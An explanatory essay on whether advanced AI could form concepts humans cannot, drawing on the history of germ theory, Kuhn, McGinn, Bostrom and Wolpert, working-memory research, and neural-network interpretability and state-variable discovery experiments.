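# Whether advanced AI could discover concepts humans cannot form, and what that would mean for curing disease, long lifespans and interstellar travel

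## What does it mean to say that humans cannot form a concept?

Many people expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to speed up research. Some also expect it to arrive at ideas no person has had, and perhaps at ideas no person could have. In their view, curing a disease, living much longer or travelling to another star might depend on an idea that human brains have so far failed to produce. A machine that could produce it would matter more than one that only did existing work faster.

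Whether AI could plausibly discover concepts that humans cannot form depends on what a concept is and what "cannot" means. People may lack a concept because nobody has worked it out yet, because they would need someone to show it to them, or because human brains will never be able to grasp it. An argument that holds for one of these cases may not hold for the others.

### Concepts, facts, theories and proofs

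The philosopher Nicholas Shea, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (2024), describes concepts as the recombinable elements of deliberate thought. Someone who thinks that birds fly combines a concept of birds with a concept of flying, and can reuse both in other thoughts. To include machines, the definition must be slightly broader: a concept is a mental or machine representation that groups things or relations together and that a person or machine can use in reasoning, prediction or action. The conceptual repertoire of a person, community or machine is all the concepts it can use at a given time.

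A concept alone is neither true nor false. "Prime number" groups together 2, 3, 5, 7 and other such numbers. It is a fact that 97 is prime, and nobody can state that fact without the concept. Euclid's argument that there are infinitely many primes is a proof, a chain of steps from accepted starting points to a conclusion. A theory is a connected body of claims that explains something, such as why the planets move as they do. So a researcher can discover many new facts, or find a long and difficult new proof, without forming a new concept.

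Shea also separates a concept from the information that a thinker stores with it. On most current theories, someone who believes that arthritis occurs in muscles is still thinking about arthritis, and a doctor who corrects the mistake adds information to a concept the person already has. But sometimes a piece of information seems to be part of having the concept. The psychologist Susan Carey argues that to grasp division properly, a child must understand that repeatedly dividing a quantity makes it smaller but never brings it to zero.

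Philosophers disagree about whether concepts are mental representations, abilities, or abstract objects such as the meanings of words (Eric Margolis and Stephen Laurence, *Concepts*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005). Christopher Peacocke, who favours abstract objects, argues that if concepts are mental representations, then "there are concepts that will never be acquired" would have to mean that some mental representations are in nobody's mind, which he considers absurd. Defenders of the representation view reply that a type of representation can lack instances, much as there can be a word that nobody has yet spoken. That answers the objection well enough to ask whether there are concepts humans cannot form.

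### How germ theory changed the questions

In the early nineteenth century, many European doctors blamed epidemics on miasma, bad air that rose from rotting matter. Medical textbooks opened with lists of "predisposing" and "exciting" causes, such as age, sex, cold, heat, climate, occupation, food and alcohol. *The Causes of Disease* (1917), an article in the British weekly *The Hospital*, later criticized those lists. It granted that the general propositions might be quite true, but said each had so many exceptions that they were of little evident help with an individual patient.

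Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor at the Vienna General Hospital, got far with only half of the concept he needed. In 1847 he concluded that doctors were carrying "cadaverous particles" on their hands from autopsies to women in labour, and he had them wash their hands in chlorinated lime. Deaths from childbed fever fell about tenfold. *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology* (2022) describes how carefully he reasoned about causes. He cited a colleague's rule that a true cause must always have the same consequence, and that an experimenter must explain every failure to reproduce it. Semmelweis produced the disease in rabbits, but he could not explain why some of them stayed well. He settled for calling the particles necessary but not sufficient, and added his own test, that removing the particles should reduce deaths.

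Historians differ over why so many colleagues rejected Semmelweis. According to *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* (2025), one view is that doctors did not yet accept that a disease could have a single cause. Another is that his explanation muddled together the two main theories of the time, miasma and contagion.

Louis Pasteur and Robert Koch supplied the other half, the idea that an infectious disease is defined by its pathogen, a particular kind of living thing that multiplies in the body. Koch identified the bacillus that causes tuberculosis and became associated with four rules for tying a disease to a microbe. Doctors could now ask which organism causes cholera, whether two patients with different symptoms have the same illness, and whether a healthy person can carry a disease and pass it on. They could also ask what would kill the organism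 and spare the patient. *Epidemiology is ecosystem science* gives one answer that chemists found, Salvarsan, an arsenic compound that Paul Ehrlich and Sahachiro Hata could use to kill the microbe that causes syphilis. Nobody who blamed disease on bad air could have set out to find such a drug, because they had no particular thing to kill.

People who lack a concept are poorly placed to say so. *Bacteriology*, an October 1887 article in *The Hospital*, complained that doctors often did not know the cause and nature of the diseases they treated, and compared them to the owner of a machine who cannot mend it because he does not know how it is built. The complaint was about a lack of knowledge, but lacking a concept feels much the same as lacking a fact, so it is hard to tell which of the two is holding up a field today.

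The example shows that a new concept can open up questions, but it is much weaker evidence that medicine stalled only because it lacked an idea. Girolamo Fracastoro proposed a rough version of germ theory in 1546. For three centuries anyone could read about the idea in outline, but doctors lacked the good microscopes, pure cultures and animal experiments they needed to use it.

### Kuhn and "incommensurable" theories

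The best-known account of this kind of change comes from Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996), a physicist who became a historian and philosopher of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that a mature science alternates between normal science and revolution. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* describes the cycle, researchers in normal science share a paradigm, meaning above all a set of admired past solutions that they copy, and they solve familiar kinds of puzzles. They ignore anomalies, the results that don't fit, or explain them away for as long as they can. If troublesome anomalies pile up, researchers lose confidence in the paradigm and the field enters a crisis. A revolution follows if a rival paradigm takes over.

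The new paradigm changes which questions scientists consider legitimate. Newton's critics complained that he had not explained what makes bodies attract each other. Once physicists accepted his theory, they stopped treating this as a fair question, and they returned to it only with Einstein's general relativity. Kuhn held that a revolution can lose answers as well as gain them, which later writers called Kuhn-loss. This may have happened in medicine. The 1917 article in *The Hospital* remarks that discussion of the general causes of ill health, once standard in textbooks, had become rather uncommon.

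Kuhn called theories on either side of a revolution "incommensurable". The word comes from geometry, where the side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no length fits a whole number of times into both. Anyone can still see that the diagonal is longer, and Kuhn insisted that incommensurable theories can likewise be compared, even though they lack a common set of terms. *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Eric Oberheim and Paul Hoyningen-Huene's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of "planet". Ptolemy counted the sun as a planet but not the earth, and Copernicus did the reverse. "Planets orbit the sun" therefore made no sense in the vocabulary of Ptolemy's followers, so it was not a claim they had considered and rejected.

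Kuhn's own experience counts against the idea that there are thoughts people cannot think, though some readers take his work as strong support for it. People have crossed every barrier to understanding that he described. As a graduate student in the 1940s, he found passages of Aristotle's physics nonsensical until he saw that the Greek word translated as "motion" also covered growth, decay and other kinds of change. Kuhn later concluded that nobody can translate such a theory into modern terms, but that a patient reader can learn it like a second language and keep it separate from the modern one.

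Scholars disagree about how deep the barriers go. Kuhn held that Newton's "mass" and Einstein's "mass" are different concepts under one name. The more common view is that Newton's theory is a special case of Einstein's, very nearly right at low speeds, which makes the break between them smaller. Ludwik Fleck, a bacteriologist whose 1935 book influenced Kuhn, had already called an old concept of disease incommensurable with the newer one, but he thought that meanings shift gradually and all the time. If Fleck was right, there may often be no moment when a field lacks a concept and no later moment when someone supplies it.

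### Three grades of "cannot"

Peacocke argues that there may be concepts humans will never acquire, either because of our intellectual limitations or because the sun expands before anyone gets that far. These reasons are very different, so it helps to separate three grades of inability.

A concept is **not yet formed** if nobody has it but people could reach it unaided, given time. The full concept of a pathogen was not yet formed in 1500. A current example may be the idea that would reconcile general relativity with quantum mechanics, if reconciling them requires a new one.

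A concept is **reachable only with help** if people would not find it by themselves but could learn it once shown. This is common for individuals. Few children would invent the concept of division, for example, but most can learn it. There can be no example for humanity as a whole in ordinary history, because some person or group first worked out everything people have taught each other, so the teacher would have to be nonhuman.

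A concept is **beyond human grasp** if no person could think with it, whatever the teaching or tools. Nobody can give an example, because anyone who could explain one would show that it belongs to another grade. People can at most refer to a candidate by description, without being able to reason with it. The philosopher Colin McGinn's candidate is whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. He thinks human minds are subject to cognitive closure about this property, meaning that their ways of forming concepts can never give them a grasp of it.

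Most of the dispute comes from shifting between grades of inability. An optimist starts with germ theory, which people worked out for themselves, and concludes that machines could have ideas no one could follow. A sceptic notes that people have learned every concept anyone has shown them and infers that no concept is beyond them, though all of those concepts came from human teachers.

### Bostrom's larger space of thoughts

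Among writers on the long-term future, the philosopher Nick Bostrom has contributed most to this idea. In "How Long Before Superintelligence?" (1998), he defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains and made a case for its arrival in the first third of the twenty-first century. In "Transhumanist Values" (early 2000s), he suggested that the thoughts and experiences open to humans are probably a tiny part of what is possible. Just as a chimpanzee cannot understand human ambitions or philosophy, humans might be unable to understand those of a greatly enhanced mind.

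*Superintelligence 5*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, sets out the three types of superintelligence in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, though it need not be faster or better at the things they can do. Speed or numbers might bring forward a concept that humans have not yet formed, but the other two grades of concept depend on quality.

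Quality superintelligence is hard to define. Pablo and Leo, in *Quality superintelligence*, a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describe it as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent", without explaining "qualitatively". In practice, the notion depends mostly on a comparison with animals. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also rely on this comparison in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They grant that intelligence is not a single quantity, but argue that there is still a clear gap between humans and chimpanzees, and that a similar gap could open between AI and humans.

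*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* draws a different conclusion from the same complexity. If abilities do not rise together, excellent performance on one type of task does not justify assuming broad abilities beyond it, and odd failures do not rule out outstanding general intelligence. A machine would therefore not need to surpass people at everything to form a concept they lack. It might do so in one area of chemistry, for example, and be no better than people elsewhere.

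### The argument in steps

Put together, the hope runs as follows.

1. Some important advances need concepts outside the human repertoire.
2. Machines could form those concepts.
3. People could test and use the results.
4. So advanced AI could deliver advances that would otherwise be closed to us.

Any of the first three steps can be false while the other two are true. Step 1 is false for an advance held up by money, clinical trials or engineering. Semmelweis's work is a reason for caution about this step, since he cut deaths tenfold without an adequate concept of a germ. Step 2 is false if machines that learn from human writing and measurements only ever rearrange the concepts already in that material.

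Step 3 has evidence on both sides. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who developed the idea of incommensurability at the same time as Kuhn, argued that a decisive experiment is possible even between theories that share no concepts. His example was Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid, where experiments confirmed Einstein's predictions and so supported the existence of atoms. The evidence on the other side is that many of Semmelweis's colleagues rejected his procedure, even though it was cheap and had an enormous effect that any hospital could check.

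How much the argument establishes also depends on the grade. If people would have formed the missing concept anyway, step 4 overstates the matter, because AI would bring the advance sooner rather than make it possible. If people could learn the concept once shown, the conclusion holds as written, and scientists could test the new idea much as they test each other's. If the concept is beyond human grasp, people would have to judge the discovery entirely by its results, such as whether patients recover or an engine runs.

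## Are there good reasons to think human minds have such limits?

The argument that some concepts are beyond human grasp usually starts from biology. The brain evolved, as the liver did, and an organ that does some jobs well does others badly or not at all. Several philosophers conclude that there must be ideas the brain cannot form. Their opponents accept the biology but reject the conclusion, because people also think with the help of writing, mathematics, machines and other people.

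### Problems, mysteries and closed minds

The linguist Noam Chomsky divides open questions into problems, which human minds are equipped in principle to solve, and mysteries, which will always elude them. In *Reflections on Language* (1975), he argues that children learn a grammar quickly from patchy evidence because their minds consider only certain kinds of grammar, which would make some other kinds very hard to learn. He thinks people do science with a similar faculty, so it should have similar blind spots. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show where the blind spots are or whether anything important falls in them.

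In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Jerry Fodor used the term "epistemic boundedness" for the thesis that the mind's structure limits the kinds of problem people can solve, and so the kinds of thing they can know. As Boudry, Vlerick and Edis explain in *The end of science?* (2020), Fodor held that any finite thinking system has some built-in structure that restricts what it can represent. He thought the idea of an unbounded mind was incoherent. His argument does not depend on evolution. If he is right, an AI has limits too, though they need not be the same as human ones.

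One reply to Fodor is that people often acquire a concept by relying on experts and instruments. Most people who think about quarks could not explain what a quark is, but they use the word as physicists do and so think about the same thing. Borrowing a word this way is enough to ask questions about quarks and hold beliefs about them, but not to do physics with them.

McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), introduced cognitive closure, the idea that a mind may be unable to form the concepts needed to grasp a certain property or theory. Closure is relative to a type of mind, so a property closed to rats may be open to monkeys. Closure does not imply that the property itself is strange. Electrons are presumably closed to monkeys, but they are ordinary parts of nature.

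To show how closure might work, McGinn imagines a mind like the one the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought people have, in which every idea is a copy of something the senses have perceived. Such a mind could never form the concept of an atom. It could still notice that ice melts and iron rusts, and wonder why. McGinn expects that the physical world would always mystify it, although the mystery would come entirely from the mind's own limits.

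McGinn thinks humans cannot form the concepts needed to explain consciousness. He argues that some natural property of the brain must explain why brains are conscious, but introspection does not reveal it, since a person in pain feels the pain and not its dependence on nerve cells. He also argues that studying the brain from outside reveals only more physical properties, which scientists can explain without mentioning consciousness.

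He also gives an argument about bats, which navigate by echoes. Just as a person blind from birth cannot form the concept of what it is like to see red, humans cannot form the concept of what a bat experiences. A complete theory of consciousness would explain how a bat's brain produces those experiences, and it is hard to see how anyone could understand the explanation without understanding what it explains.

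The argument is weakest where it infers closure from bafflement. McGinn grants that a long record of failure is suggestive but far from conclusive. He also cites John Locke as a forerunner, but Locke's example does not help his case. Locke thought the true science of matter would always be out of reach because human ideas of matter depend so heavily on the senses. McGinn concedes that Locke now looks wrong. Chemists and physicists discovered atoms by reasoning from what they could see to what they could not.

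McGinn's argument about consciousness depends on the peculiar way people know their own experiences. Even if he is right, it gives no reason to expect a similar barrier in cancer biology or rocket propulsion.

### What a dog's failure at algebra shows

Most popular arguments for such limits rely on animals. Nobody can teach a dog algebra, so some minds have limits that teaching cannot remove. Algebra is still true even though dogs cannot understand it, and a dog does not know that it is missing anything. Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, extends the argument to the paramecium, a single-celled organism that cannot answer or understand questions about physics and lacks even the idea of a question. He asks whether people might lack something equally basic.

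Dogs cannot learn algebra, but this does not show that some other subject is similarly beyond people. Dogs lack the language a teacher would use to explain algebra, and they cannot write down one step while they work on the next. A single missing ability might explain most of what dogs cannot learn, and people might have that ability.

Boudry and colleagues make this point with computers. An adding machine can only add, however long it runs. General-purpose computers developed from similar machines, but they can run any program if they have enough time and memory. Perhaps other animals are like adding machines and humans are like general-purpose computers. Neither this comparison nor one between humans and dogs can prove whether human minds have limits.

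Wolpert tries to turn the animal comparison into statistics. He asks whether any other species that has ever lived had all the abilities needed to understand physical reality, and none did. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for predicting the next case from past ones, the chance of another failure after n failures in n trials is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If there have been a billion other species, the chance that humans are the exception is about one in a billion.

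Wolpert admits that this calculation is crude. It is also unsound, because it would equally show that humans almost certainly cannot do algebra, given that a billion other species can't. The rule assumes that the next case is like the earlier ones, but people disagree about whether humans are like other species in this respect.

His argument from evolution is better. Brain tissue uses far more energy for its weight than most other tissue. Natural selection should therefore remove any mental ability that neither helped our ancestors survive nor came as a side effect of one that did. If a complete physics requires such an ability, humans don't have it.

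But this argument depends mostly on the "if". Boudry and colleagues imagine alien scientists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago and reasoned in the same way. The aliens would have noted that humans evolved among slow, medium-sized objects in weak gravity, and concluded that humans would never understand curved space. Human brains have hardly changed since then, yet people now use the theory of curved space in satellite navigation.

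### Nagel's children and Davidson's interpreters

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the philosopher Thomas Nagel offers a better comparison than the dog. He points out that people with a permanent mental age of nine can never understand general relativity, and he imagines a world where everyone is like that. These people can talk, count and ask questions, so a lack of language does not explain their limits. If one of them wondered whether there were truths none of them could understand, the answer would be yes. Nagel sees no reason why normal adults could not be in the same position relative to some higher kind of mind.

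The example shows that having a language does not guarantee unlimited understanding. It is less clear that a whole society of such people would never get past their limits. With writing and thousands of years to build on each other's work, they might come to understand more than any one of them could in a lifetime. Nagel assumes they would not, and people who think culture can extend understanding will want an argument for that.

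Nagel aimed the example partly at Donald Davidson, an American philosopher whose paper "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974) is the best-known argument that wholly alien concepts make no sense. Davidson starts from what it takes to recognise concepts in someone else. Suppose that explorers meet creatures who make complicated noises. To treat the noises as language, the explorers have to connect them with things the creatures believe and want, which requires assuming that the creatures are mostly right about their surroundings, by the explorers' own standards. Making these connections is already the beginning of translation, so if the explorers fail completely, they have no grounds for calling the noises a language. Nobody could therefore have good evidence of a set of concepts that is wholly untranslatable. Davidson also observed that Kuhn, who argued that some scientific theories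 are incommensurable, described the old ones in modern English.

This argument is persuasive against totally different sets of concepts, but an AI could share nearly all its concepts with the people who built it and have a few more. Davidson also argued that when translation breaks down at one point, nothing settles whether the speaker has a different concept or just a different opinion. That makes it hard to show that a concept is alien, but alien concepts could still exist. Nagel's nine-year-old could be right that there are truths nobody in that world could ever recognise.

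### Pen, paper and universal explainers

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing analysed what someone does when calculating by hand. The person looks at a symbol, follows a rule, writes another symbol and moves on. Turing showed that one machine working in this way could imitate any other such machine, given a description of it. A person with a pencil, clear instructions and enough paper can do the same. Modern computers are much faster, but this person could eventually finish any computation that a computer built so far can carry out.

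The physicist David Deutsch, in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), concludes that humans are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that any being could. On his view, a brain differs from a more powerful thinking machine only in speed and memory, and people can add to both. When a journalist asked him about consciousness, McGinn's favourite example, he replied, "I think nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery" (*Is science infinite?*, Scientific American). The astrophysicist Martin Rees later challenged this optimism at a meeting on consciousness in Switzerland.

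Being able to carry out every step of a computation does not mean understanding the concepts behind it. Some universal machines have so few rules that a patient trainer might teach a pigeon to follow them. Given enough time, the pigeon could then work through every exercise in an algebra textbook without understanding algebra.

Deutsch can answer that a person, unlike a pigeon, can ask what the steps are for and look for an explanation. He can add that no known explanation has proved permanently impossible to understand for people who tried hard, though every explanation they have tried so far came from other people.

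The time a computation takes also matters. Suppose a neural network contains 100 billion adjustable numbers and uses each in one multiplication to produce a fragment of a word. A person doing one multiplication per second would need more than 3,000 years to produce the same fragment. Turing's result means that a person could in principle do what the machine does, but it doesn't make the work practical.

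### Is mathematics itself too narrow?

Wolpert thinks that the usual idea of computation might reflect how humans communicate. All the mathematics people have written, including proofs, consists of finite strings of symbols from a finite alphabet. Human speech has the same form, and Wolpert finds it suspicious that the deepest laws of nature should fit a format that evolved for people to talk to each other. He suggests that an ant that could only describe the world in scent trails might also think it was lucky that scent trails were enough to describe it.

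Wolpert suggests that a proof might have infinitely many steps, or that its steps might form a continuous line, so that no step came immediately after another. Mathematicians already study some infinite systems of this kind, but they define and reason about them using finite strings of symbols. Wolpert thinks they can refer to such structures but cannot hold them in mind.

He also doubts that better tools would solve the problem. Writing and computers have greatly extended the abilities people started with, but he is not sure they have added any new kind of ability. Just as a species can only evolve from the body it already has, science may only be able to build on the mental abilities people had when they began it.

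Wolpert addresses the objection that his own essay is a finite string of symbols, so if such strings can miss important truths, one of those truths might refute him. He replies that mathematicians are in a similar position. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove every arithmetical truth or its own consistency, yet mathematicians still trust their theorems. The possibility of a refutation that nobody can state is not a reason to reject an argument.

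That is fair, but it only defends the argument against one objection and doesn't make the conclusion likely. Finite strings are also less restrictive than Wolpert makes them sound, since they can encode a photograph, a symphony or a genome. Every measurement a scientist records is a finite string, and nobody has found an experimental result that requires anything more.

His argument also gives a reason to doubt that AI will get past human limits. Digital computers work on finite strings too, so if finite strings are the problem, an AI running on ordinary chips has the same problem. Wolpert mentions a possible solution, machines that could compute things Turing machines can't, but nobody has built one. He also suggests asking our successors, including future AIs, whether there is anything we can't conceive of.

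### What tools and colleagues can add

Boudry and colleagues think writers such as McGinn conflate two kinds of failure. People lack representational access to part of the world if they cannot develop an accurate theory of it. They lack imaginative access if they have the theory but cannot get an intuitive feel for it. A tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, shows the difference. Mathematicians can prove that it has 16 corners, 32 edges and 24 square faces, but it is doubtful that any of them can picture one.

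Quantum mechanics raises the same issue on a larger scale. It makes extremely accurate predictions, but physicists still find it hard to make sense of. Boudry and colleagues ask whether McGinn and Chomsky would say that humans are closed to the quantum world. If they say yes, then people can have an excellent theory of something they are closed to, and closure is a much weaker barrier than it first seemed. If they say no, then feeling baffled is poor evidence of closure, and McGinn relies heavily on how baffling consciousness feels.

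Intuition can also improve with practice. A beginner in quantum mechanics has to trust the mathematics, while an expert can often tell that an answer is wrong before checking the calculation. Comparisons help too, and once an idea becomes familiar, people can use it to understand another. Ernest Rutherford compared the atom to the solar system, which was familiar by then, though the idea that the earth moves had once seemed absurd.

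Boudry and colleagues emphasize teamwork even more. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but the physicists involved understand it collectively. This works well for a large body of results, because people can divide it up. It is less clear that it works for a single concept, because if ten people each understand a tenth of an idea, none of them may be able to think with it.

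Boudry and colleagues want anyone who believes in permanent mysteries to show that no possible combination of tools would help. McGinn cannot show this, since nobody knows what tools people will invent. For the same reason, optimists cannot show that the tools will be good enough. Boudry and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out a permanent limit. If science does slow down, they expect each advance to take more effort than the last, rather than progress stopping suddenly.

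### How much fits in the head at once

The swamp and the wall correspond to two kinds of limit. A limit of kind means the mind cannot form a concept at all, even with more time, paper and memory. A limit of size means the mind can deal with each part but not with enough parts at once. There is much better evidence for limits of size, because psychologists can measure them.

*The Magical Mystery Four* puts the core capacity of working memory, the mind's temporary workspace, at three to five meaningful items in young adults. Wolpert gives the more familiar figure of seven. The number of items is only part of the limit, though, since many problems require people to see how several things affect each other.

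Graeme Halford, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, and three colleagues tested this in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They showed bar graphs of invented results on everyday topics to 30 academics and graduate students in psychology and computer science who were used to interpreting such data. Participants had to complete a description of each graph by choosing the wording that matched the bars. A graph of a two-way interaction might show that people prefer fresh cake to frozen, and that the preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. In a three-way interaction, a third factor changes how much the kind of cake affects that preference, and so on.

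Each factor had two values. The team tried to keep the amount of reading the same across levels, for example by comparing one three-way problem with a pair of two-way problems that had eight bars in total. They also designed the problems so that people couldn't easily split them into smaller ones.

Participants were slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and did no better than chance on five-way ones. The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) quotes one description of trying to solve a four-way problem: "Everything fell apart and I had to go back."

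Halford's experiment tested how much a person can hold in mind at one time when a problem can't easily be split into parts. It does not support his bold conclusion that people could not understand the world if it had five dimensions, since mathematicians routinely work in five dimensions, or five hundred, by writing equations. The participants already knew how to read such graphs, so the experiment does show that training alone didn't remove the limit.

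*Planning Following Stroke* describes two main ways people get around this limit. They can break a problem into parts and do the parts in turn, or they can combine several variables into one concept. Speed, for example, depends on distance and time, but a driver reads it as a single position on a dial. Someone who thinks only of the dial temporarily loses sight of that relationship.

Du and Sun (2022), in *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, also found that students combined relations better after a warm-up of completing analogies between very different things, such as a furnace burning coal and a stomach digesting food. The tasks in their first experiment involved only three or four letters, and average scores were above nine out of ten, so that experiment doesn't show whether a warm-up would enable anyone to work out a five-way interaction.

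Five factors are much harder than three because the number of possible rules grows so quickly. Suppose that whether a drug works depends on n yes-or-no factors, such as whether the patient has a certain gene or is over 60. Each extra factor doubles the number of kinds of patient, so there are 2^n kinds. A rule must answer yes or no for each kind, so each kind doubles the number of possible rules, giving 2^(2^n) in total.

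| Yes-or-no factors (n) | Cases (2^n) | Possible rules (2^(2^n)) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 |

Some of the 4.3 billion rules for five factors are simple, such as "the drug works if the patient has at least two of the five". Anyone can learn that rule, because it replaces 32 answers with a single idea. Most of the others have no such summary. With 20 factors there are over a million cases, and a typical rule can't be written in a form much shorter than the full table.

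A person can look up any line of that table but will never see the rule as a whole. Similarly, some computer-checked proofs have lines that are each easy to follow, but too many for anyone to read. However, a table with no pattern doesn't contain a hidden concept that a cleverer mind would spot. A machine would also have to store the table, though it would have more room for it.

### Which grade of "cannot" the arguments support

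Together, Chomsky's, Fodor's and Wolpert's arguments make it plausible that some concepts are beyond human grasp, but they do not identify one or show that medicine or engineering needs one. McGinn names a candidate, but his reasons for thinking it is beyond human grasp apply only to consciousness. Nagel's example of the children shows that some concepts could be beyond the grasp even of creatures with language. Davidson's argument counts only against the possibility of a mind whose concepts are all beyond human grasp.

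If Deutsch is right, nothing is beyond human understanding, and any concept people lack is either not yet formed or reachable only with help. Boudry and colleagues mostly give evidence about concepts people eventually formed on their own, such as curved space and quantum states, using tools they had made. This evidence is a good reason to distrust anyone who declares a particular subject beyond human understanding, but it can't show that people would have found every useful concept without help.

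The evidence about limits of size best supports the idea that people can reach some concepts only with help, because a rule can be much harder to find than to use. A researcher who has seen the drug's effect in 20 of the 32 kinds of patient still has 4,096 rules that fit the data, and will naturally try the ones that look simple in terms of existing concepts. If the right rule looks simple only in terms of a concept nobody has thought of, researchers might miss it for a very long time, even if they could learn it in an afternoon once shown it.

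## How could a machine form a concept that people lack?

A machine might form such a concept as a by-product of its training. Engineers choose a neural network's layout, its data and a measure of success, but they don't write its concepts by hand. Those develop during training, and some could match no human concept. How likely that is depends on whether all good learners tend to end up with the same concepts, and on whether a machine that learns from human writing can go beyond what people have written.

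### Features that nobody asked for

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. The first layer receives numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to each sum and passes the new numbers to the next layer. The last layer gives an answer, such as the probability that the photograph shows a dog.

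The weights start random, so the first answers are useless. A training program compares each answer with the right one and works out, for every weight, whether raising it slightly would make the error bigger or smaller. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this millions of times. Recognising dogs is easier if some numbers in the middle layers go up when the picture contains fur and others go up when it contains an ear. Training therefore tends to produce such numbers, although the engineers asked only for "dog" or "not a dog". Language models develop the same way, but their task is to predict the next fragment of a text.

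Researchers call the pattern of numbers that stands for something a representation, and they call one component of that pattern a feature. A feature often involves many numbers at once. If a layer has 1,000 numbers, its state is a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, and a feature may be a direction in that space. If one direction represents fur, for example, the point lies further in that direction when the picture contains more fur. Someone who inspected the numbers one by one might see no sign of the feature.

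Interpretability researchers have two main tools for finding features. One is the probe, a small program trained to predict one property from the network's internal activity. To find out whether a language model represents verb tense, researchers label thousands of sentences "past" or "present", record the model's activity on each, and train the probe to predict the label from that activity. If the probe labels new sentences correctly, the activity contains information about tense, though the network may not use it. But researchers can only build a probe for a property they have already thought of, so probes are poorly suited to finding concepts that people lack.

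A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that rebuilds the first network's activity from a long list of directions. The list has perhaps tens of thousands of directions, but the autoencoder uses only a handful for any one input, so each tends to stand for one recognisable thing. Researchers collect the inputs that activate a direction most strongly and try to name what those inputs have in common. If they all mention bridges, the direction probably stands for bridges.

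Some directions have no obvious theme. Such a direction might be an artifact of the method or a concept the researchers lack, and they may not be able to tell which by reading more examples.

### Four numbers for a double pendulum

*Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a network could identify a physical system's state variables on its own. State variables are the smallest set of numbers that fully describes the system's condition at one moment. A pendulum needs two, its angle and how fast the angle is changing. A double pendulum, in which a second arm hangs from the end of the first, needs four. The paper notes that civilisations took millennia to formalise mass, momentum and acceleration, and that people could find the laws of motion only after they had done so.

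The network's only input was video of the pendulum. Each frame had 128 by 128 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 49,152 numbers. The network compressed two consecutive frames into a much shorter list of numbers, from which it predicted the next two frames. To predict well, it had to keep the information that affected how the pendulum would move next.

The team then estimated how many numbers the system needed. Each moment of video gives one list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space, and the points together form a shape. If the shape is a line, doubling the distance from a point doubles the number of neighbours within that distance. If it is a surface, the number quadruples, and in d dimensions it grows by a factor of 2^d, so the team could work out d from the growth rate. A second network compressed each list to d numbers and had to rebuild the longer list from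 them. Those d numbers were the machine's own state variables.

The method gave four variables for the double pendulum and six for an elastic version, which are the textbook answers. Chen and colleagues rounded each estimate to the nearest even number because positions and velocities come in pairs, so their description of the method as needing no prior knowledge of the physics is slightly too strong.

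Physicists could not tell directly what the four variables represented, so the team trained a small network (a probe) to recover familiar quantities from them. It recovered the angles of the two arms with errors of about 10 degrees, and their speeds of rotation with errors of roughly 90 and 130 degrees per second. A standard linear method of condensing the same data did worse, with errors of 17 to 46 degrees for the angles. The four variables therefore contained the familiar quantities approximately, but mixed together. Chen and colleagues did not name the individual variables, and left it to future work to translate such variables into physics that people can interpret.

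The mixing is not surprising, because state variables are not unique. Angle and speed describe a pendulum, but so do their sum and difference. Nothing in the training favours the variables that a person could measure directly. The network had found an unfamiliar description of something physicists already understood, rather than a concept they lacked.

Cases where nobody knew the right variables are more promising. Chen and colleagues also used videos of flames and a lava lamp, but without a known answer they could only check that their estimates looked reasonable. A later paper, *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024), used three variables instead of the fluid's velocity at every point to describe the wake of a fluid flowing past a cylinder.

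A network can also learn something about a system without forming the concept a scientist would want. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily* on whether AI can make Einstein-style breakthroughs, describes an experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his colleagues. They gave a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model ended up with a different, wrong law of gravity for each system. Newton's concept of gravity was valuable because a single law covered every case. Mullainathan suggests judging such models by how simple and broad their theories are, as well as by their predictions.

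### Reasons to expect unfamiliar concepts

The clearest reason to expect a machine's concepts to differ from ours is that people can hold only a few things in working memory. Halford's volunteers could not follow interactions among five factors, but one layer of a neural network can combine thousands of numbers in a single step, so a feature might depend on 20 factors at once.

Machines can also take in different data from people, such as raw genome sequences or radio signals, and far more of it than anyone could read. Chen and colleagues suggest that machines with senses people lack might help find fundamental variables "that we cannot imagine". Their experiment used ordinary video, so it did not test this. Some systems also learn without human examples. AlphaZero, for instance, learned chess by self-play, so nothing in its training rewarded it for dividing up the game as human players do.

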